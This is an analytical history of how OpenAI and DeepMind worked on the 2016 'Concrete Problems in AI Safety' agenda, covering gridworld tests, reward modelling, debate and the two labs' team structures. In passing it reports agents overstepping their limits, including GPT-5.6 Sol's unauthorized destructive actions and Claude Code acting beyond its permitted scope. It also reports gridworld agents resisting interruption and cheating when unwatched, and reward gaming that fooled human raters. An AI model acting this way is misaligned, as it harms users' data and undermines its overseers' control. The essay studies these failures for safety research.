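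OpenAI now works on side effects directly. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, lists controlling side effects as a way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies this to agents that must fill in details missing from their instructions. According to *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's coding models were more likely to destroy data when they came across a user's edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting changes, and rewarded the model for leaving those changes alone. This is closer to a penalty for one kind of side effect than to the general solution Amodei and colleagues wanted.

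GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, took unauthorized destructive actions in 0.019% of internal simulations, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's June 2026 report, quoted in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI wrote that the model tended to assume it could do anything its instructions did not clearly prohibit, which is much the same reason the robot in the 2016 paper broke the vase.

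Spelling out the limits helps. In paired tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was allowed to touch, and overstepped in 17.1% of runs when that statement was removed. But a user who has to write such a statement for every request faces the original problem of having to list every vase the robot shouldn't break. The software around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a product that stops to ask before continuing, and in up to 27.7% in products that let it continue without asking.

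## How the work was split between OpenAI and DeepMind

DeepMind published several papers on side effects during years in which OpenAI seems to have published none. The two laboratories probably did not agree to divide the problems between them. Their safety researchers certainly knew each other well enough to do so, but nobody involved appears to have described such an agreement, and the teams' work overlapped considerably.

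### Evidence of cooperation

The fullest account from the time is Amodei's July 2017 interview with Wiblin. Amodei had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and he thought the two labs had similar views on AI and safety. He said the joint paper on human comparisons was partly motivated by "the idea of the orgs working together". He reasoned that if researchers at the major labs were friends, they could work out disagreements, and the labs would be less likely to come into conflict. He also encouraged listeners to apply for safety jobs at both DeepMind and OpenAI.

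Amodei did not mention dividing the five problems between OpenAI and DeepMind. He had little reason to divide them, because he wanted the two teams to build trust, and writing a paper together does more for that than working on separate topics.

The press also presented the joint paper as an alliance. Engadget (2017) described two leaders in AI teaming up, and Fortune (2017) mentioned the collaboration that December in an article about DeepMind's safety tests. Neither article explained how the teams chose what to work on.

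Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper and the 2018 paper on Atari together. Only Amodei, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, worked on both papers, so the collaboration may have depended on a few people. But the acknowledgements in DeepMind's own papers show wider contact. In 2017, DeepMind's researchers thanked Christiano for feedback on *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A year later they thanked him, Amodei, Irving and Elizabeth Barnes, who later worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, for detailed comments on a research plan. OpenAI's safety team therefore knew a good deal about DeepMind's work before it was published.

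### DeepMind's eight problems

*AI Safety Gridworlds* covers more of the 2016 list than any single OpenAI project. Its environments are grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. In several of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for every step. The researchers also gave each environment a second score, hidden from the agent, called the performance function, which measures what they actually wanted.

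DeepMind's "AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two standard RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, a form of Q-learning. The researchers trained each algorithm in 20 separate runs of a million steps each and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

| Problem | What could go wrong | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The agent presses a button that stops people from interrupting it | A2C pressed it; Rainbow did not |
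| Side effects | It pushes a box to where it can't be moved back | Both did |
| Absent supervisor | It takes a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | Both did |
| Reward gaming | It shuttles back and forth in a boat race, or puts a bucket on its head so that dry tomato plants look watered | Both did |
| Self-modification | It drinks whisky that makes most of its later moves random | Rainbow drank it; the test did not suit A2C |
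| Distributional shift | It walks into lava after a bridge has moved | Both struggled |
| Adversaries | It lets an opponent predict which of two boxes it will open | A2C did almost optimally; Rainbow became too predictable |
| Safe exploration | It enters the water while learning to cross an island | Both did, more than 100 times |

Reward gaming is the paper's name for one form of reward hacking. Its eight problems therefore include four of the five on the 2016 list, all except scalable oversight.

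In the first four rows, the hidden score differs from the visible reward, so an agent can earn full reward while doing the wrong thing. DeepMind's researchers called these specification problems. In the last four rows, the two scores are identical, and the agent has trouble earning the reward. The researchers called these robustness problems. In the lava test, for example, an agent that reached the goal in ten steps would score about 40, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5.

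The researchers acknowledged that the agents had no information about the hidden score, so little can be learned about these particular algorithms from their failures on the specification problems. The results for interruption and whisky are more informative. Q-learning estimates how good each action would be if the agent always made its best moves afterwards. This makes Rainbow indifferent to interruptions, as desired, although the researchers had to make a small change to their code to get this result. It also makes Rainbow drink the whisky, which is worth 5 points, because its estimates leave out the random moves that drinking causes. When the researchers switched Rainbow to Sarsa, which takes those moves into account, it learned to leave the whisky alone. So the property that solves one safety problem can cause another, which a researcher who studied only interruptions would have missed.

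DeepMind's researchers said they left out scalable oversight because it was harder to turn into a gridworld. OpenAI concentrated on that problem, but DeepMind had not handed it over. Three of the DeepMind researchers, Leike, Legg and Miljan Martic, had written the paper on human comparisons with OpenAI only five months earlier.

DeepMind's researchers also thought specification problems should probably take priority. An agent has an incentive to become robust, because coping better with a changed environment earns it more reward, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward from which it benefits. The argument is weaker when training is over, because the agent in the lava test could no longer learn from its mistakes. It also doesn't help much with safe exploration, since an agent that learns to avoid water by falling in has already had the accident. Still, it led the researchers to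 recommend more work on learning rewards from people, which OpenAI's safety team was already doing.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018 DeepMind's safety researchers started a blog with a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. The post kept the categories of specification and robustness and added assurance, which means monitoring and controlling a system in operation. Vika (2018) wrote in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* that future posts would broadly fit this framework. A later policy brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same three categories.

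Side effects and reward hacking fall under specification, while distributional shift and safe exploration fall under robustness. Scalable oversight is harder to place, because it is a way to get the specification right when checking the system's work takes a lot of effort. Assurance goes beyond the 2016 list because it includes research on what happens inside a neural network. Amodei had told Wiblin that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" didn't discuss this topic and that he thought it important. By April 2019 OpenAI had a safety group for it, Clarity, so both laboratories had added the same topic to the original five problems.

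DeepMind also studied robustness outside gridworlds. In an article on robust and verified AI, it described ways to check whether a network meets requirements such as resisting small changes to its input or obeying safety constraints. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team there, rejected the idea that safety is a side project. In its summary of his interview, 80,000 Hours compared this to bridge-building, where keeping the bridge up isn't a job left to a few specialists. If DeepMind's researchers generally treated safety as part of their own work, counting only the safety team's papers would understate DeepMind's safety work, as it might at OpenAI.

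On reward hacking, DeepMind's collection of examples complements OpenAI's boat race. Krakovna and colleagues drew their roughly 60 cases from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. In one, a robot was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over. The collection also includes the boat and, from the joint 2017 experiments, the gripper that fooled its human raters.

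Krakovna and colleagues also pointed out that an unexpected solution can be a good one. Their example is Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and helped it win. They knew of no objective way to separate such creativity from cheating.

### Recursive reward modelling

DeepMind's most direct alternative to OpenAI's proposals came in November 2018, a month after the amplification paper. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* to extend the method from the joint 2017 paper to tasks that people can't judge unaided. The plan assumes that a system can learn what its user wants accurately enough from feedback, and that judging a result is easier than producing it for many tasks. They acknowledged that the second assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, which can be as hard to check as to find,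 but thought it would usually hold if the user also asked for an explanation.

Their main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take far too long, so the user trains helpers first:

1. The user trains agents on smaller jobs, such as summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. The user can judge this work directly.
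2. The writing agent produces a novel, and the helpers report on it.
3. The user reads the reports and rates the novel. A reward model learns from these ratings and trains the writing agent.
4. The trained agent can then help the user to judge an even harder task.

Leike and colleagues explained the gain in power with an analogy from logic, which they credited to the debate paper. In ordinary reward modelling the agent looks for a result that the user will approve, which has the form

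∃*x* *φ*(*x*)

or "there is an *x* that passes the test *φ*". With one helper, the form becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *φ*(*x*, *y*)

or "there is an *x* that passes whatever *y* is". In chess, the first form covers a move that gives checkmate at once. The second covers a move that leaves a player ahead after every possible reply, which is much harder to verify. Each further level of helpers adds another alternation between "there is" and "for all". As with the complexity results for debate, this describes ideal agents and doesn't show that real ones would be reliable.

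Leike and colleagues called recursive reward modelling an instance of amplification, but people have different roles in the two methods. In OpenAI's amplification experiments, an agent learned to reproduce answers that a teacher had assembled from subanswers. In DeepMind's version, the user only judges the result and doesn't need to know how to assemble the answer. Leike and colleagues expected that imitating an expert's reasoning would produce agents that are easier to understand and trust. But they thought this approach might not be economically competitive, because an agent rewarded for good results can find methods that no expert would have used.

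They were also cautious about debate. They wanted evidence that telling the truth is easier than lying when a judge can't readily check the facts, and that people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. OpenAI's experiments with human debaters ran into trouble on the first point the following year.

The proposal by Leike and colleagues left at least two difficulties open. Mistakes by a helper might lead to larger mistakes in the agent it helps to train. The helpers also have to cover every aspect of the task. If no helper checks a novel for plagiarism, for instance, the writing agent can copy whole chapters and still get a high rating. The researchers suggested having one agent list things to check and another look for omissions.

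The plan covers most of the 2016 agenda. Reward hacking is one of its five main challenges, distributional shift is central to another, and safe exploration is part of a third. Leike and colleagues described scalable oversight as a narrower version of the problem they wanted to solve. They also hoped that a good enough reward model would eliminate side effects, since users could teach an agent which changes they dislike.

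Opinions on side effects didn't divide by laboratory. Leike's view was closer to the one OpenAI's safety team probably held than to that of his DeepMind colleague Krakovna, who doubted that human feedback would be enough.

### The five problems side by side

The table lists the main work that OpenAI and DeepMind published on each problem, separately or together. It leaves out CoinRun, Procgen and the robot hand, which were mainly capability research.

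| Problem | OpenAI alone | DeepMind alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | No project found | *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Nov 2017); relative reachability (June 2018) | None found |
| Reward hacking | Boat race (Dec 2016) | *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Nov 2017); Krakovna and colleagues' post on specification gaming (Apr 2020) | Learned rewards (June 2017, Nov 2018) |
| Scalable oversight | Gym tasks (2016); debate and amplification (2018); preference-trained language models (2019) | Recursive reward modelling (Nov 2018) | Learned rewards (June 2017, Nov 2018) |
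| Safe exploration | Safety Gym (Nov 2019) | *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Nov 2017) | None found |
| Distributional shift | Tests against unforeseen attacks (2019) | *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Nov 2017) | None found |

DeepMind worked on all five problems and OpenAI worked on four, so the laboratories did not divide the problems between them. They cooperated most closely on oversight, the problem that would most naturally have gone to OpenAI alone if they had split the work. They then proposed competing methods for the next step within a few months of each other.

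The two safe exploration projects also look uncoordinated. Both used constraints, but their standards were very different. DeepMind's island agent was never supposed to enter the water, even while learning, and could always observe its distance from the nearest water. Safety Gym allowed some unsafe contact, up to a limit. OpenAI's robots faced far more complicated tasks, so a standard of no accidents would have been much harder to meet. But if the teams had planned their tests together, they would probably have chosen compatible standards.

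Side effects are the problem that best fits the idea that OpenAI and DeepMind divided the work, and OpenAI could have decided to leave it to DeepMind even before relative reachability appeared. *AI Safety Gridworlds* made DeepMind's interest public in November 2017 with a side-effects environment and a discussion of possible penalties, and Christiano probably knew of it slightly earlier. But this can't explain why OpenAI didn't work on side effects in the first year after the 2016 agenda, unless the two teams discussed their plans well before they published anything.

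### Researchers who changed laboratories

By the end of 2019, Leike was leading DeepMind's agent alignment team, one of three teams in its technical group on artificial general intelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). According to Wiblin, Leike left DeepMind after four years and joined OpenAI in early 2021, where he became head of alignment. Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind by 2022 and was still working towards debate.

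Leike and Irving could both continue much of their earlier research. In 2023 Leike told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that scalable oversight was a portfolio of ways to use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. His examples included debate, recursive reward modelling and amplification, and he didn't distinguish DeepMind's proposal from OpenAI's. Irving had similarly called the three methods "closely related" in his 2019 slides. He planned to skip recursive reward modelling, DeepMind's version, unless his audience was curious, probably more because of the talk's length than any rivalry.

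Two of Krakovna's co-authors on the specification gaming post also took up ideas from OpenAI. Jonathan Uesato entered the bird-and-bicycle contest that Christiano had helped to design, and Zac Kenton later tested debate with AI judges.

The moves came after 2019, and people change jobs for many reasons, so they are only weak evidence of how the teams chose their work before then. But they suggest that the research depended more on individual researchers than on either laboratory's programme. Irving took his work on debate with him to DeepMind, and work on side effects had similarly developed around Krakovna.

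Private conversations could still have influenced who worked on what. Amodei said in 2017 that the teams collaborated a lot, and researchers who read each other's drafts can avoid duplicating work without a written plan. Published papers aren't enough to tell whether the teams coordinated this way or each followed its own interests. Emails or planning documents from 2016 and 2017 might be, especially if they showed whether OpenAI considered a project on side effects and dropped it because of DeepMind.

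## Why OpenAI's effort concentrated on oversight

OpenAI's projects from 2016 to 2019 did not cover the five accident problems evenly. The table rates each project on each problem using three tests: whether the researchers said at the time that they were working on the problem, whether safety staff took part, and whether anyone measured what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had called for. "Direct" means the project passes all three tests. "Partial" means the project fails at least one test, but the researchers either aimed at the problem or measured something the paper had called for.

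| Project | Side effects | Reward hacking | Scalable oversight | Safe exploration | Distributional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym safety tasks (2016) | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| Boat race (2016) | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Other Universe demonstrations (2017) | None | None | None | Partial | Partial |
| Attacks on game-playing agents (2017) | None | None | None | None | None |
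| Rewards learned from comparisons (2017) | None | Partial | Direct | None | None |
| Comparisons plus demonstrations (2018) | None | Direct | Direct | None | None |
| Amplification (2018) | None | None | Direct | None | None |
| Debate (2018) | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| Robots trained in simulation (2017–2019) | None | None | None | None | Partial |
| CoinRun and Procgen (2018–2019) | None | None | None | None | None |
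| Language models trained on preferences (2019) | None | Partial | Direct | None | None |
| Tests against unforeseen attacks (2019) | None | None | None | None | Partial |
| Safety Gym (2019) | None | None | None | Direct | None |

Some of these marks are debatable. The boat race is marked only partial because Clark and Amodei reported a failure without testing a remedy. The first debate experiments tested whether a judge could reach the right answer, but no agent learned from the verdicts. The 2018 Atari work is marked direct for reward hacking because the researchers compared the learned reward with the true score, although nobody built the delusion box proposed in 2016. The robots were trained in simulation and then used in the real world, which is a real shift, while CoinRun's test levels came from the same generator as its training levels.

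Four of the six direct marks are for scalable oversight, and a fifth is for reward hacking in a project that was also about oversight. The sixth, for Safety Gym, is the only one for work on another problem. The imbalance would look larger under the broader definition of scalable oversight that Leike gave Filan in 2023. That definition covers any use of AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks, so debate would also be marked direct.

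### The safety team in April 2019

The best description of the team from that period is in the slides for a talk Irving gave on 24 April 2019. In them, he divided OpenAI into capability, safety and policy, and safety into four subteams.

| Subteam | Its task, according to the slides | Link to the 2016 list |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Learn what people want by asking them questions | Scalable oversight, though not by name |
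| Clarity | Find out what a neural network is "really thinking" | None |
| Robustness | Find out what can still go wrong when the objective is right | Safe exploration by name, distributional shift in part |
| Foresight | Find out how neural networks change as they grow | None |

Of the five problems, Irving listed only safe exploration under its 2016 name. Under Robustness, he asked whether anyone would know that a system had achieved its objective, whether disasters would happen during training, and whether some inputs would cause bad behaviour. The first question is close to the half of distributional shift that concerns recognizing failure. The Robustness questions also start from a correct objective, which matches the distinction Amodei and colleagues had drawn between wrong objectives and failures of learning.

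The slides don't use the term "reward hacking", but they cover a form of it, in which a system scores well with its human judges while the actual result gets worse. One slide, under a heading about how direct human feedback might break, graphs the reward a person predicts and the actual reward as an AI system gets stronger. The next slide shows what the team wanted instead, with the two staying roughly equal.

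Side effects appear only as part of the team's overall goal. Irving wrote that AI systems should reliably do what people want, "even if we understood all the consequences". A robot that breaks a vase while nobody is looking fails that standard, but no subteam was assigned to prevent such side effects.

Irving's slides are good evidence of how the team divided its subjects, but not of how much work each one received. He worked on Reflection and spent most of the talk on it, and the slides include no staff numbers.

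### Interpretability and scaling as additions to the agenda

Clarity worked on interpretability, the attempt to find out how a neural network reaches its outputs. Amodei had told Wiblin in 2017 that this matters for safety because a system that does the right thing for the wrong reasons may do the wrong thing in other circumstances. In an example from Irving's slides, the image classifier GoogLeNet was given an image of a punching bag with a woman beside it. It assigned a higher probability to pole dancing because of the woman, although she was obviously there to punch the bag. Irving noted that this might be a valid statistical inference from the training data but was still bad.

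At first, Clarity planned only to examine what networks were computing. The team hoped later to remove unwanted computations through training or by editing the networks directly. OpenAI's interpretability research led to the discovery of multimodal neurons, units in a network that respond to the same idea, such as superheroes or mental health, in both pictures and text. A Future of Life Institute interview with Dario and Daniela Amodei about Anthropic lists this work with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" among the safety research that members of Anthropic had done together.

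Irving also saw a use for interpretability in debate. A very capable agent would have too many thoughts for a person to inspect, but an opponent that could see them could point the judge to a malicious thought. He thought this would require combining the two methods and said the details were unclear.

Foresight studied what happens as networks grow, partly to help OpenAI judge whether and when very capable AI might arrive. The main result was the scaling laws. According to Anthropic, several of its future founders developed them in 2019 and showed that AI systems improve predictably as their size and training data increase. Some of the founders had noticed earlier that the computation used for the largest models was growing tenfold each year. It was doubling every 3.6 months, about seven times as fast as Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer chips. Partly because of the scaling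 laws, the same people led the effort to train GPT-3.

The scaling work doesn't look much like research on accidents. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one recalled that it took place within the safety team because the team's members thought forecasts would help others take them, and safety, seriously. Irving's slides support the first part of this recollection, since they list the group that studied scaling under safety. But the work also led to a much more capable model and must have taken time that the same people could have spent on the accident problems.

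A shortage of staff can't fully explain why OpenAI had no project on side effects, the only problem on the 2016 list that nobody there had worked on. As the safety team grew, it took on two subjects from outside the list before it took on side effects.

### Learned rewards as an answer to several problems

The researchers rarely said in talks or interviews why the team left some problems alone, so most explanations rely on remarks they made for other purposes. Those remarks best support the explanation that the safety team expected learned rewards to address several of the five problems at once.

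The 2016 paper suggested that better oversight would help with side effects. In July 2017 Amodei went further, describing side effects to Wiblin as one particular way of specifying the wrong reward function, in which the designer leaves out the 10,000 other things they care about. On that view, a reliable way to get the reward right would remove the need for a separate project on side effects.

Amodei also gave a general argument against writing rewards by hand. A goal such as holding a good conversation contains a lot of information. A designer who tries to program all of it will probably make a mistake, and a simpler reward will leave most of it out. In the experiments on human comparisons, people supplied this information through their choices instead.

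Two years later, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving, then at OpenAI, said that OpenAI was broadly trying to achieve safety through reward learning. He divided the work into the machine learning itself, the way people respond to questions, and supervision of agents stronger than people. According to his slides from the following month, OpenAI wanted AI systems to be moral, honest and corrigible (willing to accept correction), but nobody had satisfactory formal definitions of these concepts, so the team would learn from people's answers instead. The same reasoning counts against a general penalty on side effects, which needs a formal definition of impact.

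In 2023, Christiano wrote that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and he contrasted this with attempts to define human values or low impact formally. He said he had held this view since 2015. He also thought that much of the earlier alignment research would be necessary only if learning from people took an impractical number of judgments. This is the closest any of them came to explaining the missing project on side effects, but Christiano was defending his work on human feedback and did not describe any decision about that project.

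The four subteams fit this explanation well. Feedback on behaviour can't make exploration safe, because an agent has to do something bad before a person can give it a low rating. Feedback given in training also can't cover every situation a system will meet afterwards. OpenAI assigned both of these problems to its Robustness subteam. Reward hacking and side effects, which better feedback might reduce, had no subteam of their own.

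Still, the team never tested whether human feedback would prevent side effects as expected. It could have run the vase experiment that "Concrete Problems" proposed in 2016 and checked whether an agent trained on human comparisons learned to walk around the vases. The training might have failed, because people can penalize only the damage they notice, and in 2017 a camera angle had already hidden a robot gripper's failure from human evaluators.

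### A few researchers and their interests

The second explanation is the researchers' own interests. Christiano had begun writing about learning from human evaluations in 2015, and he made it his project when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. The safety team then had two members, including him, and Amodei expected a third within weeks. The third was probably Irving, who arrived in mid-2017 and wanted to start with human feedback and then go beyond it with debate. In a team of three, the interests of two people could set the direction without any decision by OpenAI.

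Amodei, Christiano's manager, also influenced the choice. Christiano recalled that he had considered starting with simulated feedback, to show that a system could learn from a practical number of judgments, but Amodei persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling.

Amodei told Wiblin that he was using the 2016 agenda and the new paper to show sceptical colleagues that they could do concrete safety work with current systems. Some of them replied that they now understood what he meant by safety work and how it could be done. An agent that learns to do a backflip from a person's clicks is a good demonstration for such an audience. A small team may have preferred oversight partly because it produced a visible result quickly, though this is a guess.

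Personal interest explains less about the later years, when OpenAI could support research that was not part of Christiano's or Irving's programme. At least five people, including Achiam, worked on the Safe Exploration team at some point.

OpenAI also kept its emphasis on oversight after Irving left for DeepMind and Christiano left at the start of 2021. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, Schulman and Jeffrey Wu named three main pillars: training with human feedback, training AI systems to help people evaluate, and training AI systems to do alignment research. They reported some progress on the second. People found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when the model wrote critical comments on them. But they acknowledged that OpenAI was "currently underinvested" in robustness and interpretability.

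This continuity suggests that oversight was no longer just one researcher's preference. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because Leike took over the team from Christiano and had worked with him on learned rewards since 2017.

### The pull of language models

Language models were well suited to research on oversight. Irving said in March 2019 that natural language was the most important domain for debate, because people use it to discuss abstract ideas and subtle moral ones. That year, Amodei told a journalist that he wanted a language model that people could give feedback to and that was strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values.

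In Anthropic's 2024 conversation, after he had left OpenAI, Amodei made the stronger claim that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models had not been smart enough for it. GPT-2 and GPT-3 contributed to the safety team's interest in oversight, but if he is right, that interest also helped to produce the models.

"The whole reason" is probably too strong, since another co-founder immediately added forecasting as a motive. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that his group at OpenAI had believed more firmly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computation and that the models would need something in addition to scale. He told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2 had made him confident in scaling. Scaling therefore had an appeal apart from safety. These recollections also come from founders of a company that builds large language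 models and presents safety as its purpose, so the founders have an interest in remembering the two as a single project. The remarks from 2019 are better evidence, and they support the more modest claim that the safety team wanted stronger language models partly so that people could train them through feedback.

OpenAI's focus on oversight began before the move to text, with experiments in 2017 that used games and simulated robots, but the move helps to explain why the focus lasted. A model that only writes summaries can't knock over a vase or crash during training, so side effects and safe exploration came to seem less urgent.

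The move did not do the same for distributional shift. In 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei had disagreed about generalization at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected an abrupt change somewhere above human level, where nobody has training data. In the 2016 paper's notation, *p<sub>0</sub>* here is everything people can supervise and *p\** is what a much stronger system does.

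Irving's example came from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot he worked on in about 2022. It had learned to answer factual questions without making racist statements, but after the researchers also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. His interviewer pointed out that more capable models may generalize better. Irving partly agreed but thought nobody should rely on it. So the researchers who had concentrated on oversight still faced distributional shift, and they disagreed about how serious it was.

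### Failed test environments and work done elsewhere

Disappointing test environments explain some of the gaps. Amodei's Universe demonstrations on safe exploration and distributional shift led to no further work, and the only obvious reason for him to drop those subjects was that Universe failed.

But the experiments on human feedback succeeded even though they also used toy environments (Atari games and simulated robots). Gym Retro also offered a synchronous replacement for Universe from April 2018, but the safety team doesn't appear to have used it to study distributional shift. The lack of a good platform probably delayed work on two of the problems, but it doesn't explain why the team preferred oversight.

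The idea that OpenAI left the other problems to researchers elsewhere has even less support. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that he wanted more work on how systems behave in new environments, which he thought got little attention compared with the "stampede" into mainstream AI. He said that adversarial examples already got a decent amount of attention but should probably get more. OpenAI then published on both adversarial examples and safe exploration, which a team avoiding crowded subjects would not have done, since the 2016 agenda had called safe exploration arguably the most studied of its five problems. DeepMind's interest in side effects may have discouraged a project on them at OpenAI after late 2017, but this is a guess.

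### Methods that also improved products

OpenAI launched its first commercial product in 2020, so demand from customers can't explain what the safety team chose to work on in 2017. But the method was broadly useful from the start. Amodei told Wiblin that it could solve machine learning tasks whose rewards were too hard to specify, and that it helped with safety for the same reason. A safety team at a lab that wanted more capable agents could expect support for such work.

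Customers probably mattered more for what happened next. Christiano recalled that his team improved its summarization work until it seemed ready for production, and that some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its customers on average preferred InstructGPT to models without this training. It also called its commercial service a very useful environment for alignment research, because customers brought a wide range of tasks they were willing to pay for. InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback, roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. A company can justify that expense more easily when customers notice the result.

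Constrained RL had no comparable use at OpenAI, which sold access to language models rather than robots that learn by trial and error. The last paper in that line of research appeared in 2020, the year OpenAI released its first product. The timing is consistent with a commercial motive, but none of the researchers said that was why OpenAI dropped the subject. Commercial value also can't fully explain what OpenAI funded. More robust models would have been better products too, but robustness was one of the two areas that OpenAI said in 2022 it had neglected.
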